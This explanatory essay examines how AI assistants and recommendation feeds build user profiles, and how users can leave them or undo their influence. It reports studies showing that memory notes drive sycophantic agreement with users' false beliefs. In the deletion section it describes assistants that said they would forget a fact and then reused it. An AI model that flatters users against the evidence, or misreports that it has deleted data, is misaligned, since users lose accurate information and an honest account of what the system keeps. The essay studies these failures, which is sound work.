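# Exit and reversibility in AI systems that shape what users believe

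## How AI systems build and use a profile of a person

Many AI systems adapt to the person who uses them. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry facts from one conversation into the next. Companion apps, which act as a friend or partner, draw on months of earlier conversations, and recommendation feeds choose posts and videos based on what each user reacted to before. Over time, such a system can change what a person believes and wants. Exit means that people can stop using the system, and stop it from using their data, without undue hardship. Reversibility is how far they can undo the effects of past use, both in the company's systems and in themselves.

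A profile is everything a system stores or infers about a user and uses to adapt its output. In an assistant, the part of the profile that carries over between conversations is called memory. Some of a profile consists of raw records, such as the text of a chat. The rest is derived data, meaning summaries, inferences and other records the system makes from what the user said or did.

### One remark in an assistant

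*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how a belief moves through an assistant's memory. A user mentions in passing that their school taught them the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye, which is false.

The provider stores the chat. The language model that wrote the replies keeps nothing of it, because its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, do not change while people chat. Whatever carries over must therefore arrive as text. A separate step extracts a short note from the chat, perhaps "User learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space", and adds it to a memory bank. When the user opens a new conversation, software retrieves the notes that seem related to the new question and places them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. With D for the past conversations, M for the memory bank,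 q for the new question, R(q) for the retrieved notes, G for the model and y for its answer, the sequence is:

M = Extract(D)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R(q))

The answer depends on the notes as well as the question, so two people who type the same words can get different replies. Some products skip the search. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) infers from system prompts extracted by users that assistants usually paste all the notes into the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. The model then receives the Great Wall note even when the user asks about dinner.

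ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of single facts that the assistant wrote down during conversations. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reads many past chats and builds a profile of the user from them, and in mid-2026 it rebuilt the whole feature on that process. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the new system also revises old entries, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one after the date has passed. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI warns on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may omit details. Memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

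Since August 2026, Claude has saved short topic files during a chat. Before that, it summarized conversations after they ended. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Paying users also have a separate tool that searches their old chats. Health, religion, politics and similar topics stay out of memory unless the user switches them on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

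With permission, Gemini can draw on a person's mail, photos, searches and YouTube history as well as their conversations, and Google includes "insights derived from" the photos. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that this material often far exceeds what the model can read at once, so the system has to select and condense it. This leads to mistakes. For example, the system may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the user bought them for a brother. Venkatachary also describes "tunnel vision", where a user's fondness for coffee shops dominates the plan for a trip to Australia.

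OpenAI's demonstration illustrates how much memory can change ChatGPT's answers. Without memory, ChatGPT planned a few free days in Singapore with regular stops at hawker centres, the city's food halls. With memory, it ranked hawker centres last of five options because the user dislikes cramped seating, and it built the trip around wildlife photography. The personalized plan is more useful but narrower, and a user who reads only that plan cannot easily tell what was left out.

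### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT extracts from conversations and keeps as memories. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who requested their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the study. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, with 2,050 entries in total. ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without a detected request from the user.

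That figure depends on how the researchers detected requests. They searched the user message just before each entry for trigger terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found 84 matches. This search could miss a request worded as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", or one made a few messages earlier. A larger worry is that the terms Dash and colleagues list are all English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could also count messages that weren't requests, since "save" appears in questions about saving money. Even if the search found only one request in five, users would have started only about a fifth of the entries.

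The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of entries. They used GPT-4o to sort entries into categories such as emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators 93% of the time on average. One entry recorded that the user had been "feeling lonely at times", and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they lacked ready access to doctors. But the category is broad. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and beliefs in only 11%, so about one in seventeen of all entries recorded a belief. About 7% of all entries contained data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such data unless asked.

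Most entries were faithful to what the user had said. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. These data come from the older saved-notes design. OpenAI's background process runs without a user request, so the share of entries that users ask for has probably fallen since.

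### One click in a feed

A recommendation feed builds its profile from a user's actions. The social network X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and updated it in May. Readers can follow a single click using the documentation from X (2026).

Suppose a user clicks on a post about a diet from an account they do not follow. The feed keeps a history of each user's engagement, for which X gives likes, replies and shares as examples; clicks are among the actions that its model learns to predict. When the user next opens the feed, one part of the system converts the history into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the user's interests. It compares this list with similar lists for posts from across the network and picks the closest matches. Another part collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. After filters have removed duplicates,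 old posts and blocked accounts, a model estimates for each remaining post the probability of 15 actions, among them liking it, clicking on it, lingering over it, following its author and reporting it. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and shares raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. The posts with the highest scores fill the feed. If a click makes the user's history look more like that of people who read about diets, the feed shows more posts about diets, and the user's reactions to them are added to the history. If the user then follows a post's author, that account joins the pool of followed accounts, which the feed draws on separately.

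The code X released for its algorithm does not appear to include the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Without them, outsiders cannot work out how much one click matters. X has also removed every hand-built feature from the system, so users may have no readable entry, such as "interested in diets", to find and correct. The system may hold only a user's history and the numbers a model computes from it.

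### Where influence ends up

The remark and the click can each leave traces in five places.

| Place | From an assistant | From a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Chats, uploaded files, connected mail | Log of likes, replies, clicks and viewing |
| Derived data | Notes, summaries, inferences | Embedding of the user, predicted reactions |
| Model weights | Traces of chats used in training | Patterns learned from engagement |
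| The user's surroundings | Contacts made or dropped, decisions taken on advice | Accounts followed, groups joined, contacts made |
| The user's own mind | Beliefs, wants, habits | Beliefs, wants, habits |

An AI system can rebuild profile data cleared from one place using data left in another. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, OpenAI may create new memories from the remaining chats. In Claude, deleting a chat does not delete a note derived from it.

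AI companies can also train models on some of this material. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. Venkatachary writes that Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but does train it on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help to answer those prompts. Training mixes one person's remark with data from millions of others, so the model's weights hold no separate record of it that an engineer could find and erase.

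The provider has little control over a user's surroundings or mind. Accounts the user follows keep posting whatever happens to the engagement history, and no setting can reset a belief. Experiments on people would be needed to learn whether beliefs revert on their own after use stops.

### How a profile returns a belief to its holder

Months after the remark about the Great Wall, the same user asks whether the wall is visible from space, this time without giving an opinion. The software finds the old note because it concerns the same subject, and the model's answer shifts towards it. The reply looks like independent confirmation, although part of it comes from the user's own earlier claim. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In its familiar form, the model agrees with a view the user has just stated. With memory, the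 user doesn't have to restate the view, and one note can affect many later conversations.

Xiang and colleagues placed a false but natural-sounding memory before factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the false memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Notes extracted from a conversation can mislead a model more than the full conversation does. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user voices a misconception, then measured how often a model adopted the user's mistake on questions it would otherwise have got right. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier chat. When it had notes from three commercial memory systems instead, the rate ranged from 18.1% to 41.2%. On science and medicine, the rates stayed below 4%. Bensal and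 colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the note-taking step, which tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, one of the three systems, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user explicitly admitted the error.

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for the worst cases. They gave 18 models sets of notes about a user and questions that called for a neutral answer, and counted an answer as a failure if it deferred to the user's beliefs or self-image recorded in the notes. The median failure rate on these sycophancy samples was 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, and three models failed on every sample.

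The researchers searched for samples that cause failures, so this rate does not represent ordinary use. One model proposed pairs of notes and questions, another scored how badly three target models handled them, and the search refined the pairs that caused the worst failures. Human reviewers then checked that the results were plausible. A sample also counted as failed if just one of three answers went wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy scenarios closely resemble real use, but realistic questions can still be rare. The benchmark does show that the weakness is widespread and that memory contributes to it, since failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the notes off.

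More controlled comparisons find smaller effects. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, labelled the validity of each claim in advance, and counted only agreement that the claim did not deserve. A one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, while a profile of someone else barely changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so a figure for one model should not be applied to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate for deployed products.

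The effect of a real user's history on sycophancy varies by model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models a memory profile of each student along with requests for personal advice. Agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when given the students' full conversations.

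The effect of a profile also depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models random user personas with demographic details and personality traits. The models generally became more emotionally validating, but they challenged the user's framing more often when giving personal advice and yielded more when debating as peers. A warmer tone is therefore poor evidence that a model has changed its content to agree with the user.

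Developers can filter troublesome notes out of the prompt, but this can also remove helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tested including only notes that closely resembled the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0% to 60%, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. At the 60% threshold, the assistant flattered less mainly because it hardly used its memory.

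## What exit and reversibility mean

If the user with the Great Wall note stops using the assistant, the company may still keep the note, and the user may still believe the false claim. A person can therefore have exit without reversibility. Someone might close an account in a minute and still be influenced by the assistant years later. A person can also have reversibility without exit, as when someone who cannot bear to leave a companion app may still be able to clear what it has stored.

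### Leaving, pausing and complaining

Exit requires that a person stop using a system, that the system stop using their data, and that the burden of leaving be one they can bear. Several familiar actions achieve only part of this.

Opting out ends only one use of a person's data. For example, a ChatGPT user who opts out of model training still receives answers that draw on memory. Pausing temporarily stops the system from adapting to the user, but the company keeps the data used for adaptation. Deleting an account can amount to exit if the company also stops using any copies and derived data it holds elsewhere. Even then, deletion doesn't change the weights of a model the company has already trained on the user's chats. Removing an app from a phone may not affect the data the company holds or how the company uses it.

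In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman contrasted exit with "voice", which means complaining to improve a relationship without leaving it. According to Tufts University's summary, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, people dissatisfied with a group can leave it or stay and try to persuade its members and leaders to change. Leaving may also improve the group, because departures signal that something is wrong. Voice often takes more effort and causes more stress than leaving. Hirschman saw that a believable threat to leave gives a complaint more force, but that people who have already left no longer complain.

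Exit and voice both start from dissatisfaction, so they protect people poorly against influence they enjoy. A user may be delighted with an assistant that keeps confirming a mistaken belief, and the company then sees neither complaints nor departures. Voice is also weak because a user who tells an assistant to stop agreeing so readily is addressing the product, and the people who design it may never hear of the request. At best, the request changes the replies that this user receives.

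A formal right to leave also differs from the ability to leave. A woman who has talked to a companion app every evening for two years can delete it whenever she likes, but she would lose the conversations and something she has come to treat as a friend. An office worker whose assistant holds three years of project notes has the same right to leave but could lose the notes. Part of each loss comes from giving up something good, which no provider could prevent. The rest comes from the provider's choices, such as offering no way to export the notes. The provider is responsible only for the part it causes, although the user bears both.

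A reasonable test of whether a system is too hard to leave is whether an ordinary user could leave without giving up work, care or company they depend on. There is no fixed line, and by this test the same app can be easy for one person to leave and nearly impossible for another.

### What should be undone?

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes two ways an effect can be reversible. It may fade when nothing sustains it, or people may be able to reverse it if they try. For example, a belief might weaken by itself after daily conversations with an AI system stop, while a stored note is more likely to remain until someone deletes it.

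The goal for the company's records and models is fairly clear. The system should treat the user as if it had never had the data. The goal for the person is harder to state, because people often change for good reasons. Three invented cases show the difficulty.

- Ruth believed that NASA had staged the moon landings. A chatbot went through her evidence point by point, and she dropped the theory.
- Daniel had never listened to opera. After a year of an assistant's suggestions he goes every month and loves it.
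- Ines has discussed the news with an assistant for two years. She has firm opinions about housing policy and cannot tell which of them came from the assistant.

The simplest goal would be to return each of them to their earlier state, but Ruth would then get a false belief back, and Daniel would lose a pleasure. Ines might like the idea, but two years of reading, work and talking to neighbours have also changed her, and going back would undo those changes along with those the assistant caused. There is also no special reason to regard the earlier state as a person's own. As the philosopher John Christman writes at the start of *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), no person is self-made, and outside influences help to explain everyone's values. Ruth, for example, may have picked up the moon theory from a video.

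Another goal is to return the person to the state they would be in now if they had never used the system. This keeps the rest of their life in place and removes only what the system caused. But a change can be good whatever caused it. Under this goal, Ruth should go back to believing the landings were staged if she would still believe it without the chatbot. Daniel should keep his taste for opera if a colleague would have taken him anyway, and lose it otherwise, although the taste is the same in both cases. Nobody can observe what Ines would think now if she had never used the system. Researchers can compare many users with similar people who never used it, which helps measure how much the system changes people. But the average difference does not show which of Ines's opinions would have turned out otherwise, so it gives an individual like her little guidance about what to undo.

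### Changes a person approves of

A third goal is to let people keep whatever they endorse on reflection. Ruth is glad to be rid of an error and Daniel is glad about the opera, so neither has anything to undo. This fits an influential account of personal autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern one's own life. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's version, in which autonomous people can reflect critically on their desires and accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

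But a person's approval of a desire may have the same source as the desire itself. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been raised to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wishes. If she reflects, she will side with obedience, as her upbringing trained her to do. Christman goes further, suggesting that thorough conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, even over an entire life. An assistant that agrees with a user for months could similarly strengthen both the user's opinion and their confidence that they have thought it through.

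Christman's response is to examine how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions from Christman's paper, which come to this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

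Daniel meets these conditions if he would have been content to watch a year of suggestions build his taste, and if nothing kept him from thinking clearly about it. Ines is in a worse position. The first condition is hypothetical, so she need not have paid attention at the time, but she can't tell whether she would have resisted unless she can reconstruct what happened.

Ruth's case falls partly outside the theory, because Christman mostly discusses preferences and leaves open whether it applies to beliefs. That gap matters for AI systems that inform people, because someone can follow an argument attentively, without resisting it, and still end up with a false belief. A chatbot could argue another user into the moon theory as openly as it argued Ruth out of it. Beliefs also need support from the available evidence, a standard for rational belief that Colburn attributes to the social theorist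 Jon Elster. Ruth's new belief meets this standard, unlike her old one.

Elster is better known for his account of adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. In the fable that gives his *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them because he cannot have them, so a society that counts only satisfied wants would overlook any harm in keeping them from him. Similarly, if Daniel's assistant suggested opera and hardly anything else, his satisfaction is weak evidence that it served him well. He may even be worse placed than the fox, who knew about the grapes, because he may not know what else he could have chosen.

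A reviewer of the book in the London Review of Books was not convinced that such adaptation is irrational. Most people come to like what they can get and lose the taste for what they can't, and the reviewer saw no reason why they shouldn't. In the reviewer's view, the fox is irrational because he deludes himself about the grapes. That view seems right for Daniel too. His taste doesn't need defending just because an assistant supplied the operas, but it would be suspect if it depended on a mistake, such as believing he had tried other kinds of music fairly and found them dull.

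Colburn draws the line at covert influence, meaning influence that explains a person's commitment only as long as it stays hidden from them. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. The viewers think they want ice cream because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving, and in both cases the frames no longer explain their commitment.

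Influence can go unnoticed without being covert in this sense. People rarely decide to become hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. Daniel can learn exactly how the assistant chose his operas and still love them for the singing. If he had asked the assistant to help him enjoy opera, he would have been deliberately shaping his own wants, which Elster calls character planning. Colburn argues that this can support autonomy.

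The Great Wall note comes much closer to covert influence, because a user who knew that the assistant's reply drew on their own earlier remark would have little reason to treat it as confirmation. The effect depends on the user not knowing where the reply came from, even if no one at the company intended this.

Even a full history does not settle whether a person's earlier or later judgment should count. *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People cannot fully judge in advance what their later life will be like for them, and afterwards they judge it with preferences that the experience gave them. Opera is a mild case, but a year ago Daniel might have been appalled at spending as much on tickets as he now thinks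 worthwhile, and neither judgment is neutral. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone who changes gradually, one recommendation at a time, may never face that choice.

### Being able to reconsider

A more modest goal is to restore the person's ability to reconsider a view and let them decide whether to keep it. To reconsider it, they must be able to notice that the system influenced it, find material that the system did not select, and change their mind without facing serious consequences.

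Ruth then keeps her new belief and can check the chatbot's arguments against other sources. Daniel keeps going to the opera and can also browse music that wasn't chosen based on his profile. Ines gains the most, because a dated record of her conversations would let her see which opinions she already held when a topic first came up and which ones the assistant introduced. She might keep all of them. Christman makes a comparable point that if people need therapy before they can reflect on their motives, they need therapy in order to be autonomous, and Ines may need a record in the same way.

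People need only have the ability; they don't have to use it on every opinion. Colburn counts a person as endorsing a value if they would judge it worthwhile on reflection, even if they never reflect on it. In Colburn's example, a gifted geneticist and pianist devotes herself to curing cancer without ever deliberately weighing science against music. It would be pointless to demand that she do so, or that Daniel formally review his love of opera.

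This goal can conflict with deletion. If Ines erases her chats when she leaves, she also erases the best evidence of where her opinions came from. She would do better to save a copy before having the company delete its own. She should also be careful about asking the same assistant to help her review the chats, since it may draw on what it remembers of her opinions and repeat them to her.

The ability to reconsider is also hard to observe. In a survey, a person who could change their mind but sees no reason to will give the same answers as a person who cannot. Researchers therefore still need to compare users with people who never used the system, even though few users would want to become like those people.

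### The value of keeping a choice open

Ines does not yet know whether the assistant's views on housing are sound. Environmental economics provides a reason to protect her ability to reconsider before she finds out. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs itself lowers the activity's net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

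Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in a simple model. A planner decides whether to preserve or develop a piece of land, now and again in a later period. Development is permanent. The planner does not know the later benefits of preserving (P) or developing (D), but will learn them before the later decision. If the planner preserves the land now, the expected later benefit is

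with learning: E[max(P, D)]

because the planner can pick the better option after seeing both. A planner who fixes the later decision in advance, using only averages, expects

without learning: max(E[P], E[D])

The difference between the two is the option value. It is never negative, because choosing with more information cannot be worse on average than choosing without it. The option value also does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

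Suppose that developing the land will bring a later benefit of 6, while preserving it will bring either 10 or 0 with equal probability. Preservation is worth 5 on average, so a planner who ignores learning intends to develop and expects 6. A planner who waits to learn the benefit of preservation will preserve the land if that benefit is 10 and develop it otherwise. That planner expects 8, so the option to wait is worth 2. If immediate development would earn more than 2 extra in the first period, the planner should develop now.

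The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires a commitment that cannot be reversed, uncertainty about the outcome, and an opportunity to learn more. By these standards, Ruth gains little from being able to return to the moon theory, because she is very unlikely to learn anything that would make her want to. Ines gains a great deal from being able to go back, because evidence on housing policy keeps arriving and some of it may count against what she now believes.

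Fisher also points out that learning and flexibility depend on each other. Postponing a decision is useful only if the planner will learn something in the meantime, and that information is useful only if the planner can still act on it. Similarly, users who understand how an AI assistant has influenced them can do little about it if they can't realistically leave, and users who are free to leave may not know they have reason to if they learn about the assistant's errors only from the assistant.

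The comparison with land is inexact in one respect, because Fisher's planner uses the same measure of benefit throughout, while a person who changes may come to measure benefits differently, as Paul's work shows. If two years with an assistant have changed what Ines wants from a housing policy as well as what she believes about it, she may not draw the same conclusion from new evidence as she once would have.

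Waiting can also gradually reduce the benefits of an action or miss an opportunity altogether, as *Adding important nuances* notes. A student who refuses to use an AI tutor until its long-term effects are known could finish school before then. Making the effects reversible is often a better way to keep a choice open, because the student can start using the tutor now and change their mind later.

### Do providers owe their users reversibility?

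An argument for such a duty can start from three premises:

1. Influence on a person's beliefs is acceptable only if the person can leave it.
2. Leaving is real only if the system stops acting on what it learned about the person.
3. What remains in the person is acceptable only if they can find it and revisit it.

If all three are true, a company whose system influences beliefs must let people leave without excessive hardship, stop using their profiles when they leave, and give them a way to trace what the system told them.

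The first premise looks too strong. Children cannot leave their parents, and in many places the law requires them to attend school. Parents and schools shape beliefs more deeply than any app, yet few people think upbringing or education is wrong because children cannot leave. Exit must therefore be one safeguard among several. Parents can complain to a school, voters can change what it teaches, and a pupil hears from many teachers who disagree with one another. The Tufts summary of Hirschman calls it a sign of oppression when people can neither leave nor speak up. The premise is more plausible if it requires either a way out of an influence or a real say in it. Individual users have very little say in how an assistant or a feed works, so the way out matters more for them.

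Even in this form, the premise is only a minimum requirement. A chatbot that deceives someone in a single evening has wronged them, even if they could easily have ended the conversation.

Ordinary relationships are compatible with the second premise, which concerns what the other party does with the knowledge it keeps. A woman who ends a friendship does not expect her former friend to forget her, and a patient who changes doctors has left even though the old practice keeps a file. But if the former friend kept using old confidences to steer her decisions, she would rightly feel that she had not got away. Similarly, a person can leave a company that keeps a locked archive for legal reasons, but she has not left if the company keeps her profile active and uses it to choose what she sees in another of its products.

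Model training is a harder case. A model trained on Ines's chats will keep answering other people after she leaves, and her remarks may have changed its weights very slightly. She may object for privacy reasons or because she wants no part in the product. But that trace is mixed with other people's data and gives the company hardly any power over her. The second premise requires the company to stop training on her chats if exit includes ending its use of her data. It does not clearly require the company to retrain its existing models.

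One objection to the third premise is that learning is supposed to last. Books, teachers and friends have permanent effects on people, and people forget where most of their knowledge came from. Hardly anyone remembers who told them that Paris is the capital of France. If beliefs were acceptable only when people could trace their sources, most of what anyone knows would be unacceptable.

People can revisit a belief without remembering its source. Anyone who doubts that Paris is the capital of France can look it up. Remembering the source matters more when a view depends on which facts were selected and emphasized, as Ines's opinions on housing may. She could confirm every fact the assistant gave her and still not know what it left out. The source matters most when the influence worked only because she was unaware of it.

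The influence of books and teachers is also easier to examine than that of a personalized system. Every reader of a book gets the same text, so readers can compare notes and critics can respond in public. Students in a class likewise hear the same lesson. An assistant gives each user different replies in private, based partly on a profile that the user may never have read in full, so nobody else can notice a slant. Friends are a closer parallel because they also tailor what they say and say it in private. But a friend usually talks to a few people, while one company can influence hundreds of millions through the same design. This is a difference of degree, and it supports a duty to keep the influence traceable rather than a ban on lasting effects.

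Given these objections, a company's duty is only to stop influencing users and give them the record, not to put them back as they were. If it tried to argue Ruth back into the moon theory, or to reduce Daniel's interest in opera, it would be exerting new influence on them without being asked. For an assistant, the record is the conversations and the notes derived from them. For a feed, it would have to include the posts the user saw, because the user could learn almost nothing from the list of numbers that represents their interests.

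## Deleting what an assistant remembers

A user who regrets telling an assistant something may want to keep the assistant and remove only that fact. Deletion means removing chosen records so that they no longer affect the system's output. It can fail because the assistant has often used the fact in later replies and notes, which remain after the user deletes the original message. The influence that stays in a company's records and models is called system residue.

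### Why a deleted fact can come back

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested whether Gemini would still use a personal detail after the user deleted the messages that stated it. The test user wrote "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether it was possible to swim, and which museums to visit. Gemini lets people delete single messages, and the user deleted every one that mentioned Paris by name. Gemini's warning about swimming in the Seine and its list of museums, headed by the Louvre, stayed in the chat. The user then asked for help with a job application that included a question about preferred cities, and Gemini wrote that the user preferred Paris. The test took place outside France, so the user's location is unlikely to explain the answer.

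Copilot and ChatGPT failed in simpler ways. A user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and told Copilot to forget it. Copilot accepted the request but used the fact again because the chat still contained it. ChatGPT mentioned a fact right after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Both are single demonstrations from August 2026, so they show that deletion can fail but not how often.

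The cause lies in the model's context, meaning the new question and whatever earlier messages the software includes with it. Any of those messages may leave information in the reply, and the reply may later become part of another context. Ohrimenko therefore defines a message's dependence set. It contains the message, every reply that had the message in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on. For a message m:

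Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ whose context included m

To delete m correctly, the system must remove everything in Dep(m) and keep everything else.

Ohrimenko works through a conversation of eight messages, in which the user writes the odd-numbered ones and the model the even-numbered ones. In message 1 the user says they live in Paris, and in message 2 the model acknowledges it. Suppose the software supplied these contexts:

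| Reply | Messages in its context | Goes with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

The dependence set of message 1 is {1, 2, 4, 8}. Reply 6 is kept because the model wrote it from message 5 alone, and the user's questions are kept because the model did not write them. A search for messages about living in Paris would find only 1 and 2. If only those were deleted, anyone could still work out the city from 4 and 8.

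A short context does not solve the problem. Ohrimenko also ran a version in which the model received only the last five messages. The city still showed in reply 8, even though the model could no longer read message 1. It could still read reply 4, which it had written when message 1 was in its context.

The definition is deliberately strict, and it removes some replies that never used the deleted fact. It can also miss revealing text that the user wrote. If the user had separately written "I usually run next to river Seine", that sentence would reveal the city but would not be in the dependence set, because no model produced it. The user would have to notice and delete it too.

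### The cost of thorough deletion

The more often a system has used a message as context for its replies, the more it must delete along with that message. Chat software commonly includes the latest exchange in the context for the next reply, so each reply depends on the one before. Deleting one message then means deleting every later reply in the conversation.

If an assistant condenses a hundred chats into one summary and reads it before each answer, every answer depends on all hundred chats. ChatGPT builds a summary like this in the background. To meet Ohrimenko's strict standard for deleting the remark about the Great Wall, OpenAI would have to rebuild the summary and remove every reply that drew on the old one.

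Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM to limit the computation that deletion requires. For each question, it retrieves at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. It also keeps a graph with an arrow from each message to every reply that used it. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM follows the arrows and removes whatever they lead to. It could treat a summary as another reply and regenerate it from the remaining sources.

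In one test, a simulated user told the system ten facts about each of 100 fictional people, then asked it to delete one fact per person. DeLLM then answered 2.5% of the questions about deleted facts correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% that the same models scored with no memory at all. It still answered all the questions about the other facts. When the user simply asked an ordinary assistant with memory to forget the facts, it still answered 96% to 98.5% of the questions about them. This is good evidence against relying on a request in the chat, but little evidence about delete buttons, which remove text before the model can read it.

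Deleting by similarity is a fairer comparison. Ohrimenko tested this on 20 of the fictional people, using a system that removed every message resembling the unwanted fact. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate meant removing so many messages that the system's accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

Giving the model less text to read sometimes made the assistant less useful. On questions about long conversations between two people, DeLLM scored 79% with one model, compared with 84% when the model could read everything. But on a collection of longer biographical facts, it scored 89%, compared with 68%, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to search through. Keeping deletion possible doesn't have to make an assistant worse, at least with the two small OpenAI models in these tests.

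The system could also show users the dependent messages and let them choose which to delete. Someone removing an old address may be happy to keep a restaurant tip that depended on it, while someone removing a diagnosis may want every trace gone.

### Testing deletion with invented secrets

To attribute a leak to something the user once said, researchers have to rule out lucky guesses. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing pairs of assistants. One assistant received a message containing an invented secret and compiled its records into a summary, and then the original message was deleted. The other assistant went through the same steps with a harmless message. It served as a never-exposed comparison, or a matched account that never had the information.

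The researchers then asked each assistant one direct question, such as what the user's code was. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the exact secret in 136 of 200 cases. On a second set of 200, built from unfamiliar templates and vocabulary, it did so in 128. The twins that had never been exposed to the secrets produced none of them in either set.

Deleting the message left the secret readable in the summary, which joined the stored messages word for word. When the assistant kept no summary, deleting the message worked.

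A second experiment ruled out that explanation. Each secret now consisted of a region, a code word and a number, stored in separate memory records, and the rule for combining them was public. Memory held no complete copy of the secret. Three small open models, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, still assembled the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases, and the never-exposed twins again scored zero. When the researchers left the number out of memory, no model recovered a full secret, but the models still disclosed the region and the code word in 66% to 100% of cases. An assistant can therefore reconstruct a deleted item even when a search for its full text finds nothing.

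When the system removed every summary that had drawn on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero in every setting the researchers tried. This method applies the idea of a dependence set to summaries. Another safeguard only stopped the assistant from saving the secret again, and the assistant still disclosed the secret just as often because the old summary remained in place.

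Saleh and colleagues also found that a careless test can make deletion look successful. Mistral and Phi-3 at first appeared to recover nothing. In a later run, the researchers kept the full replies and found that both models revealed the secret in about two thirds to three quarters of cases. The scoring program had missed it because it checked the wrong part of the answer.

The perfect result after rebuilding depended on a complete list of which messages had gone into each summary, which a commercial assistant that rewrites its notes many times may not have. The secrets were also exact codes, so they could be detected by checking for a match. A belief such as the one about the Great Wall could survive in a paraphrase, or in a vague note about what the user was taught at school, and this test would not detect it.

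### What the delete buttons remove

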